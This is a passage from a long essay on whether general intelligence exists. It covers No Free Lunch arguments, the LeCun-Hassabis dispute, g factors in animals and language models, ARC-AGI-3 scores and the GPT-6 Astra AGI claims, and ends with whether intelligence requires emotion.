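Wolpert and Macready accepted that the problems people face in practice are never spread evenly over all the possibilities. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) insists that the theorems are not a recommendation to assume that they are. A method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it meets, and the fact that those problems have regularities doesn't show which method fits. Suppose the person filling the boxes had made the row symmetrical instead of keeping the coins together. That would also be a regularity,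 but Carl would find a coin in three of the four possible arrangements and Dina in only two.

A method can still favour regularities in general without betting on one kind. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some methods do better than others if problems that shorter programs can describe count for more. It also shows that some methods do very well on every structured classification problem, although a computer could only approach them in the limit. Wolpert objects that this just assumes a preference for short programs. That is true, but hardly anyone who expects the future to resemble the past would reject a similar assumption. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

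Choosing between algorithms is itself an algorithm, so an AI system couldn't escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing between them, though Yampolskiy suggests it could. Wolpert gives the example of two scientists who test the same set of methods on the data they have. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the method that did worst. If all problems count equally, the second scientist's predictions about new cases are better than the first's as often as they are worse.

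In AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun makes a related argument by counting. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and LeCun treats each one as either on or off. Two fibres could send four different signals, and there are 16 ways to sort those signals into "yes" and "no". A million fibres could send 2^1,000,000 signals, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number. (LeCun gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of ways to sort them, which is far too low.) The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, can carry out only a tiny fraction of these ways of sorting.

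LeCun is right about that, but almost all of those ways of sorting have no pattern. Specifying one would require listing the answer for every signal, and no computer that fits in the universe could store the list. Failing at them is therefore no evidence that humans are more specialised than an AI system could be. The theorem rules out a mind that does better than chance across all conceivable problems, but not one that can learn almost anything with a pattern. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as unachievable because it covers everything computable. But Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, so the theorem's main assumption doesn't hold for their measure.

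Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks can devote almost none to each, so a specialist will beat it. But a good learner doesn't have to prepare for every task in advance. Someone who could learn either Finnish or plumbing puts no effort into Finnish until the lessons start. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that practice at one task can also help with another, but add that training one model on tasks that compete for its capacity can make it worse at them.

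### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS" and that human generality was an illusion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes most of the exchange. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he argued that brains, like today's large AI models, are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. That is close to Deutsch's claim that humans are universal. Hassabis also found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess and gone on to build 747s.

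Hassabis is right that general and universal intelligence are different, since an agent can have a very wide range without succeeding in every computable environment. It is less clear which standard he thinks humans meet. Goldfeder and colleagues quote an earlier definition of his, in which AGI can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. Humans meet that standard by definition. Being able to learn anything computable is a much higher standard, and the objection to Deutsch, that a brain that can carry out any computation won't necessarily be able to learn everything, applies here too.

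Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. With limited time, memory and attention, we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think we feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them". LeCun illustrates this with a gas. A physicist describes it with a few numbers, such as its pressure and temperature, and ignores how each molecule is moving. Those movements could contain a strong pattern that our minds aren't equipped to notice. Intelligence tests wouldn't reveal such blind spots, because the people who design them include only tasks that humans can do.

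So feeling general is poor evidence of being general. But this argument doesn't show how big our blind spots are, because we would notice nothing whether they were huge or trivial. People have also discovered some of them. Nobody can see radio waves, but physicists worked out that they exist and engineers built receivers.

LeCun's best example is an imaginary operation in which a surgeon cuts the optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. Signals from neighbouring points in the scene would then arrive in parts of the visual cortex that are far apart, but neurons there mostly connect to others nearby. LeCun says that even someone who had this operation in infancy would never learn to see as well as we do.

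This is convincing as a claim about the visual cortex, but a person has other ways to solve the problem. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a scientist who recorded the scrambled signals for long enough could work out which fibres belonged next to each other, then build a device to unscramble the signals. Our sight is much more specialised than our reasoning, and the argument that humans are specialists works best for abilities like sight.

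### Chollet's limited generality

The AI researcher François Chollet took a middle position in the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. Chollet distinguishes systems by how far they can go beyond what they already know:

- **Local generalisation** means coping with foreseeable variations within one task, or a well-defined set of tasks.
- **Broad generalisation** means coping with unforeseen situations across a broad category of related tasks.
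- **Extreme generalisation**, in its human form, covers the whole range of tasks that fall within human experience. Chollet calls this "generality".
- **Universality** would cover any task that an agent could practically tackle in our universe. This is still much less than the No Free Lunch theorem's "all possible problems".

Chollet credits humans with generality in this sense but says that it is "only 'general' in a limited sense". Part of the evidence is how people plan a round trip through a number of cities. They do so much worse at finding the longest route than the shortest that the simple rule of always picking the farthest city outperforms them. People also cannot handle shapes in four or more dimensions. A mind with no built-in assumptions about space would have no obvious reason to find the longest route so much harder to work out than the shortest, so this difficulty probably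 reflects assumptions that humans are born with.

In ordinary English, something can be general in a limited sense. A general hospital, for example, treats a wide variety of human patients but not animals. Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms, but they make a better point when they warn that people forget the limit and then make imitating humans the goal of AI research.

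Chollet's examples also mostly concern what people can do in their heads. With a method and simple tools, people can learn to do many more things than they are naturally good at. Anyone can learn the farthest-city rule in a minute and follow it with a map and ruler, and mathematicians routinely prove theorems about four-dimensional shapes they can't picture.

### Tasks that humans can't do, and tasks they didn't evolve for

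A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and is designed to be impossible to reverse. If a hash with a 256-bit output is as strong as intended, the only way to reverse it is to guess, which would take more than 10^51 years at a billion billion guesses a second. Neither humans nor machines can do this, so our inability to do it doesn't count against human generality even under Yampolskiy's definition, which requires an agent to learn only what some other agent can learn.

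Memorising a million random digits is a fairer test, because any cheap memory card can store them. Yampolskiy suggests proving that a task is beyond us by showing that an average person would need more than 120 years to learn it. A million digits over 120 years is only 23 a day, so the difficulty is remembering the earlier ones, and Yampolskiy notes that people have memorised 100,000 digits of pi. A billion digits would mean learning one every four seconds, day and night, which is clearly impossible. But this limits how many digits a person can remember, not which ones, and the limit disappears if the person is allowed a notebook.

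People may be unable to predict from a photograph of the eye whether someone smokes, rather than just worse at it than software. A fair test would give them thousands of labelled photographs to practise on, as developers do with the software. If they still couldn't learn it, the argument's second premise would be true for people working without computers. People with computers can already do it, because they built the program that does. So whether humans have this ability depends on whether their tools count, as it does in comparisons of human and AI performance.

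Spaceflight is hard to explain if humans are specialists. Our ancestors gained nothing from being able to steer in orbit, and our intuitions about it are wrong. To catch up with a spacecraft ahead in the same orbit, a pilot has to slow down first, drop into a lower and faster orbit, and climb back up later. Speeding up would lift the craft into a higher orbit, where it would take longer to go round and fall further behind. People worked out the correct maneuver from theory and then trained astronauts to do it.

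Goldfeder and colleagues hold that humans adapt extremely well, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Spaceflight refutes this claim if it is taken literally. They could reply that spaceflight combines older skills, such as planning, making tools, talking and spatial reasoning. But a range that includes everything people can build from those skills also includes nuclear physics, opera and tax law, so "specialised" no longer means much. They could more plausibly reply that no single person could get into orbit, since it took thousands of people and centuries of written mathematics. Spaceflight would then be better evidence that human societies are general than that one brain is, although each of those people still had to learn a job that no human had done a few generations earlier.

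### What follows for AGI and human-level AI

If "general" means able to learn anything that any agent can, then AGI and human-level AI are different ideas, but no program could be AGI. Very few people use the term this way.

Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the word "general" and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to beat humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They don't define "useful". They would measure this intelligence by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect it to depend on specialised parts, and think, for example, that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry.

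Much of this disagreement is about words. Most people would count an AI system that could learn any human task as AGI, and a commenter in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out that LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass us in every area where humans are intelligent. Range and level also remain distinct whichever name we use, since a machine that could learn everything we can, but less well, would be adaptable without being superhuman.

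Hassabis's view, like Deutsch's, allows for a machine that is general but much weaker than humans because it has less memory or a slower processor.

Majumdar's approach is the most precise. Any claim that a system is AGI has to specify a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score the results, and how much time, computing power and other resources the system can use. One of Majumdar's nine conditions for AGI is breadth, which requires that

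*P*(score ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

*P* is the probability for a task drawn at random from the stated mix, *θ* is the pass mark and *δ* is the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose *δ* is 10% and a system can handle a hotel's bookings and phone calls but not its complaints. The same system has enough breadth for a hotel where complaints make up 5% of the work, but not for one where they make up 30%.

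Majumdar proves that a system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another, using mixes that contain only one task each. It is odd to call a system general when there is only one task, but the hotel example shows that the result also holds for ordinary mixes. Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can stop a system from qualifying. The proof doesn't establish this, because it requires a change larger than *δ*. If a system fails at 1% of its tasks and the definition allows failure at up to 5%, it will still have enough breadth until tasks it can't do replace about 4% of its work. So a system's generality can depend on the mix of tasks even if small changes to the mix don't stop it from qualifying.

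If generality is relative, the term "general" needs a stated range of tasks. The most natural range for AGI is the tasks that an adult human can learn, including with pencil and paper. A below-human general intelligence would cover that whole range, but less well than we do. A system that matched us throughout it and could also learn to infer people's smoking habits from photographs of their eyes would be more general than we are. Even Yampolskiy, whose definition of AGI is absolute, describes dolphins, elephants, mice and humans as general over different but overlapping sets of tasks.

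## Animals and AI systems as test cases

Children are the most familiar example of general intelligence below the adult level, but they are human and usually reach that level. The other real candidates are animals and AI systems.

### General factors in animals

Biologists look for general intelligence in animals much as psychologists look for the g factor in people. They give many animals of one species the same set of tasks and check whether those that do well on one task also do well on the others. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, researchers have reported a g factor in mice, dogs, non-human primates and some birds, and it typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in performance. *A Modular Mind?*, a study of seven primate species, gives figures of 23–44% for earlier work on mice and about 40% for humans. Most earlier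 studies had used rodents or compared whole groups of species, so Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) tested cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*.

According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a 2017 review by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik extended the dispute over whether g causes good performance beyond humans to many other species.

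The percentages are less impressive than they look, because they depend partly on the number of tasks. If there are *k* tasks and every pair has a correlation of *r*, the largest factor explains this share of the variation:

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

Five tasks with a correlation of 0.25 therefore give 40%. Four tasks with no correlation give 25%, which is above the lowest figure for mice. Small samples can raise the figure further by chance. Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of 19 AI models on five tests, which removes any real connection between them, and the largest factor still explained at least 41% of the variation in 5% of the shuffles. According to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, researchers often speak of a g factor when one factor explains more than 30% of the variation and every task contributes to it in the same direction.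 The second condition is much harder to meet by chance.

Even a large and genuine factor need not come from a general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes. For example, a species might have 100 independent minor abilities, such as noticing a faint sound or keeping still, and be tested on five tasks that each use a random 50 of them. Any two tasks would share about 25 abilities and correlate at about 0.5, so the largest factor would explain about 60% of the variation. That is more than most studies report for any species, although this hypothetical species has no general ability.

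The cause may also be motivation rather than thinking. If experimenters reward every task with food, the hungriest mice may try hardest at all of them. Similar figures in two species can also have different causes. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals' scores depend more on learning by association, while humans are more likely to look for rules. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, a study of dogs, describes the common factor it found as "only a statistical construct" that needs validation before anyone treats it as a candidate for g.

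As with people, these figures measure differences between individuals, not how broad any one mind is. Experimenters also choose tasks that the animals can at least attempt, which for mice might include mazes and smell tests.

If some of these factors reflect a shared ability to learn or remember, then animals with brains far weaker than ours can have an ability that helps with many different tasks. *A Modular Mind?* sets out the rival view, that minds consist largely of specialised parts that evolved independently. One argument for it is that brain damage can destroy many human abilities separately, though not all of them. Whichever view is right, even chimpanzees can learn too few kinds of task to be a clear case of below-human general intelligence.

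### The same analysis with language models

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, applied this method to AI by treating language models as the test takers. The data covered 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because developers tend to stop reporting old tests and early models came out before the newer tests existed. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82.

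Nineteen models had scores on all five core tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and postgraduate science. A single factor explained 90% of the variation in their scores, compared with the 40–60% that Krakauer gives for humans.

Much of this comes from progress over time, because later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer therefore fitted a trend line to each test and measured how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date. One factor still explained 77% of the variation, so a model that was good for its time at mathematics was usually good for its time at programming too. Krakauer compares this with an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation.

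The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to what happened when the models were divided by period. These figures are for four of the five tests, leaving out postgraduate science:

| Models released | Number of models | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

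Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all built bigger models with more data, then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering. That is plausible, but the last figure comes from four models on four tests, which Krakauer accepts is too few for a significance test. The earlier fall might instead have happened because models were approaching full marks on some tests. As they do so, the differences between their scores become small and partly random, so the test correlates less with others even if nobody has specialised.

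Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations between the five tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interpreted this as a sign that the general factor had been hiding trade-offs, with models gaining one ability at the expense of another. But removing the factor would produce negative correlations even without trade-offs. All five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average, which leaves scores that add up to about zero for each model. With five tests, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. They linked competition mathematics with postgraduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

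A strong general factor can exist among language models, as among animals, even if each one has a narrow range of abilities. All five tests consist of short written problems with checkable answers, so they can't show whether a model that does well on them could also run a hotel. To find out how broad a language model's abilities are, we have to look at what a single model can do.

### Whether early chatbots were general

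The case for treating early chatbots as AGI rests on the range of things each could do. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) argued that ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, even though they invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. It compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could be programmed to do many different things.

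Agüera y Arcas and Norvig described five ways in which the models were general. The models covered almost any topic, performed many kinds of task, worked in dozens of languages, and could in principle handle any type of input, including images and sound. They could also learn a new task from instructions, which matters most for this argument. Engineers train a narrow system for tasks chosen in advance, but a user can give a language model a task nobody planned for, such as finding "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, like "give" and "take".

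Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to information tasks that people can pose and answer in words and that have measurable results. This range is very wide, but it excludes sailing a boat or building up experience over months in a job. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of zero on four of the ten human abilities, including storing long-term memories. The early chatbots were therefore broad across written tasks but had large gaps elsewhere.

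One objection is that a model may look general only because its developers trained it on text about almost everything anyone would think of testing. A huge encyclopedia covers every subject too, but it cannot learn. Chollet has argued that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data. Ilić and Gignac reached a similar view from their own analysis. They suggested the term "artificial general achievement" because the models' scores seemed to reflect accumulated knowledge more than an ability to solve new problems.

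Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly accept this. When a person passes a law exam, we assume that they understand related questions, but developers often tune a model narrowly to the exam. The objection is strong against the breadth of topics and languages but weaker against learning from instructions, because the training data can't contain a task that someone has just invented. Even so, an invented task may closely resemble familiar ones, and finding opposites and counting letters are common exercises.

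Another objection is that these models learn inefficiently. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mention hundreds of gigabytes of training text. At six characters a word, 300 gigabytes is about 50 billion words, which would take a person who heard or read 20,000 words a day nearly 7,000 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since evolution gave people a head start and a trained model can pick up a simple new task from a few examples. Slow learning also makes a system weak rather than narrow if it can eventually learn almost anything, unless the definition of AGI requires efficient learning.

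Some critics object to how the models work, regardless of what they can do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who replied to the article in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), has said that such models learn to sound human but have no idea what they are saying. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that passing a well-designed test should be enough, however the system works, and that if it isn't, someone should design a better test.

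That is reasonable, but it makes their case depend on tests that training data can't help with much. On the evidence from 2023, the early chatbots are still the closest thing to a real general intelligence below human level. They could attempt most written tasks, including some that nobody had trained them for, and did worse than a skilled adult at most of them. But they already wrote faster than people and covered more subjects.

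### Games without instructions

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed to measure how well a model learns when its training helps as little as possible. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It gives an AI system a series of simple, abstract games that the system has never seen, without explaining the rules or the aim. The system has to try things to learn how each game responds, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

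The organisers tested about 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles, and people could solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human standard for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. Counting actions shows how much experience a player needed, which counting wins would not.

The first results strongly supported the critics. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. These models were among the best available in the spring of 2026 and could answer difficult questions in most academic subjects, but they lacked an ordinary person's ability to pick up a new game.

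By the autumn, the results varied enormously between models. Two earlier tests in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use still pictures, and the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives these scores:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
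| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, is a good current candidate for a weak general intelligence. Like other chatbots, it can discuss almost any subject, translate text, and write programs. It also solves most of the picture puzzles, but it makes almost no progress in games that ordinary people can finish. All three tests are abstract puzzles, so they measure only a small part of what it can do. Haiku knows far more and writes far faster than most people, so its intelligence is uneven as well as weak.

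Inkling 2 Small scores almost the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5 on both picture tests, but their scores on the games are 70 points apart. If results can differ this much between two tests from the same series, a good score on one kind of reasoning is a poor guide to performance on another.

The leap from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 took less than two months and looks like the sudden jump that Deutsch predicted, but the underlying improvement may have been more gradual. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of arithmetic tests that award no marks for a partly correct answer. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get a five-digit answer right only 3% of the time. At 90% per digit it will succeed 59% of the time, and at 99%, 95% of the time. ARC-AGI-3 may work similarly. ARC Prize expected AI systems to need far more actions than people even in games they solved, but found that once the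 best models understood how a game worked, they generally played about as efficiently as people.

### Two scores for one model

The software around the models also contributed to the leap. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative "provider adapter" also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations. This is why GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter.

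The difference was even larger at the low reasoning setting, where Astra scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% with the adapter. This suggests that Astra could usually work out the games, and that its main difficulty in the standard set-up was retaining what it had worked out.

The standard set-up is like playing a game with a notebook but forgetting your train of thought after every move. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage this, and using the same set-up for every company's model makes the comparison between models fair. OpenAI objects, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, that its models keep their reasoning in training and in its products, so discarding it makes them worse at learning over time. People took the test with their memories intact, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison with humans. The standard score still reveals a real weakness, because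 a person who had to rely on notes would probably write better ones after the first few mistakes.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote itself compact notes in an improvised shorthand, such as an instruction to extend one part of a mechanism and retract another. A third set-up let it run programs, and it built tools for particular games. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. Recalling answers from training data can't easily explain this, since the games were new.

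In November 2026, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition on 4 December with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. The competition and the ranking of commercial models may not use exactly the same games, but a team that set out to do well on this one test roughly matched GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard set-up, which is a reason for caution about what such scores mean.

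So a high score is good evidence that a system can learn new games of this type, but it doesn't show that the system is general. The evidence that GPT-6 Astra is general comes from its ability to learn these games and also do mathematics, programming and office work. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

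### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said that "AGI has arrived". A few days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

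AGI Society compared the claims with the published evidence a week after the launch. Apart from ARC-AGI-3, the scores it collected included these:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical work by typing commands | 57.9% |
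| AutomationBench | Automate work that takes several steps | 41.4% |

These tests cover a very wide range of tasks, and no earlier type of AI could have attempted all of them. The scores look extremely uneven, but percentages from different tests are not directly comparable because test writers choose how hard to make each one. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench would be excellent if skilled people scored 30%, and poor if they scored 95%. To show that a system is above humans at one thing and below them at another, we need to know how people score on both tests.

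OpenAI's internal figures are more useful here because they cover tasks its staff already do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its AI agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involved starting the training and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In October they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. An engineer who failed at about half of such tasks would soon lose the job. Yet OpenAI's models also solve mathematics problems that very few people could.

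GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, which a good assistant usually does easily. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, in a test on real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt could therefore be from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to about 91%, if every question was equally difficult for it. Even at the higher rate, an employer would have to check its work.

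"Human-level" doesn't describe these systems very well, but neither does "simply weaker than people", because no single level describes both their mathematics and their judgement about what a user wants. Developers have raised the weaker scores quickly, but the stronger ones are rising too, so these models may never be roughly equal to a person.

### Agreement on the scores and disagreement about the label

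Most people arguing about whether Astra is AGI accept the same test results. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, and neither Brockman's supporters nor his critics need to dispute them. They disagree partly about what "AGI" means and partly about what Astra would do in situations nobody has tested.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has met that standard for one kind of game and would have to meet it for everything else. Judging by OpenAI's own figures, its agents still seem to fall short of its Charter's work-based definition, even in AI research. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Astra has a much stronger case under Pennachin and Goertzel's older definition, which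 is based on breadth. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider AGI to have been achieved by 2023, so in their view Astra can only be a better AGI than the ones before it. Four academics at the University of California San Diego have also argued in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived, according to Johnson, who writes for the university.

Two people can agree that a model has a very wide range and serious gaps, but disagree about whether to call it AGI because only one of them requires AGI to have no serious gaps. More tests won't settle this kind of disagreement, since the two can already agree about everything the model does.

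Unlike the other objections, Marcus's includes a prediction. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", with the best performance in areas where answers are easy to check. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have also proposed a test of ten very different tasks, and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. So far, the large gap between Astra's results in mathematics and in office work fits Marcus's prediction fairly well. It doesn't show that the weakness is permanent, though, and models have improved at unfamiliar games much faster than even ARC-AGI-3's designers expected.

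## Whether general intelligence requires emotion

The tests that GPT-6 Astra took measure what it can do, and a system might pass all of them without ever being afraid, bored or proud. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky doubted that intelligence could be separated from emotion so easily, and wrote that the real question was "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions". Bartneck, Lyons and Saerbeck (2017), in *The Relationship Between Emotion Models and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this question is still open. It is hard to answer partly because people use "emotion" for at least four things, and general intelligence might need some of them but not others.

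### Four things called emotion

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital the night before an operation and makes a lot of jokes. A nurse works out that the patient is frightened, which is recognising an emotion. The nurse then speaks gently and looks concerned, which is expressing one. The nurse's own worry makes the nurse put down the paperwork, watch the patient more closely and remember the case the next day. An internal state that has effects like these is a functional emotion, whether or not anyone feels it. The nurse also feels the worry, which is experiencing an emotion.

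People often feel, express or recognise an emotion without doing all three. Actors express grief they don't feel, poker players hide their excitement, and confidence tricksters recognise loneliness very well without sharing it.

A system that understood people's emotions poorly would do well at fewer kinds of task. If it couldn't tell that a customer was angry or why a pupil had gone quiet, it would do badly at selling, teaching and nursing, and would misunderstand most novels. It would still be somewhat general, because it might still learn subjects such as navigation and tax law.

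Emotional expression matters less, since a person with a paralysed face is no less intelligent and a system could do most cognitive work in a flat voice. Expression is also not good evidence of underlying emotional processes. Bartneck and colleagues mention a robot whose face could move in only two ways but still produced a considerable range of emotional expressions. They recommend a "black box" approach for such characters, in which designers imitate the results of human emotion and ignore the processes behind them.

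Most of the serious disagreement is therefore about functional emotions and feeling.

### The argument from limited resources

A general system would probably have many goals and too little time for all of them. In 1967 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, argued that a mind that works on one thing at a time needs a way to interrupt itself. Someone writing a letter, for example, should stop if the kitchen catches fire. Simon thought that emotion provides this interruption in people, since fear replaces the current goal with a more urgent one.

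The physicist Claudius Gros has extended the argument from interruptions to the choice of goals in general. Gros (2011), in *Emotional control*, starts from three things that every agent is short of: information about the world, time to decide and computing power. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent that sets its own goals has far more options than it can pursue.
2. To find the best one, it would have to work out the long-term consequences of each.
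3. No agent can do this, however powerful its computer is.
4. So it needs a quick, approximate way to rank its goals and switch between them.
5. Emotions do this in humans and other animals, so an advanced AI would probably need them too.

Two points support the third step. If small errors in a forecast double every day, then extending the forecast by ten days requires starting measurements about a thousand times more precise. *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (Gros, 2021) adds that an agent in a society also has to predict other agents, who are trying to predict it. If all the agents become more intelligent, predicting each other becomes harder.

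Gros's best example of the fourth step is a game of chess. A player who tries to win against a rival may try to lose to a young son or daughter without making it obvious. Both aims require the same skill at chess, and affection determines which one the player adopts.

Gros's later paper turns this idea into a design for a program that decides which game to play next. After each game, the program classifies the experience as satisfying, challenging or boring. It also has a "character", which is the share of each kind of experience that it is meant to have. It then adjusts how often it chooses each game so as to make the following quantity as small as possible:

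*D* = Σ *P* × log(*P* / *E*)

The sum runs over the kinds of experience. *P* is the share the character specifies for each kind, and *E* is the share the program gets. *D* is zero when the two match exactly.

Suppose that the program's records and its character look like this:

| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess games | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Go games | 50% | 50% | 0% |
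| Character | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The program matches its character if it plays Go three quarters of the time and chess the rest. A program that maximised challenge alone would always play Go. If weak opponents left only 15% of this program's recent games challenging, the shortfall from the 40% set by its character would temporarily push it towards Go. The designer could also add a chat room to the options without inventing new emotions, because a conversation can be satisfying, challenging or boring too.

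This argument supports, at most, a need for functional emotion. Gros accepts that synthetic emotions would be equivalent to ours in function but not necessarily in how they feel. The 2021 paper suggests that the purpose of feelings is to let us notice and control our drives. A person who couldn't feel hunger as hunger would just go for the food. But this only requires a system to detect its own drives and sometimes overrule them. A robot's program can read a number that represents its need for power and still put off recharging until the job is finished, and nothing in the argument implies that this would feel like anything.

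### Whether ordinary value estimates would do

Even the case for functional emotion depends on how broadly the term is defined. In Gros's design, a game counts as boring if the program's estimated chance of winning stays high throughout, say above 70%. AlphaGo already calculated that chance for every position, so this version of boredom just adds a rule to an ordinary value estimate.

*Artificial Emotion*, a survey of the debate by Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), reports a similar view from LeCun. He equates machine emotions with two parts of an AI system: built-in costs, which define what is bad for it, and a trained "critic", which predicts future costs. On this view, autonomous agents will inevitably have equivalents of emotion. That may be true, but mainly because the definition is so broad. The survey also describes a robot with a battery sensor that moved more cautiously as its power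 ran down, and calls this behaviour "anxiety-like". A phone in low-power mode also limits its activity to save its battery, but hardly anyone would say that phones have emotions.

If a functional emotion is anything that sets priorities and interrupts what an agent is doing, a general agent with limited resources almost certainly needs some, which is not very surprising. It would be more interesting if such an agent needed something closer to human fear or anger.

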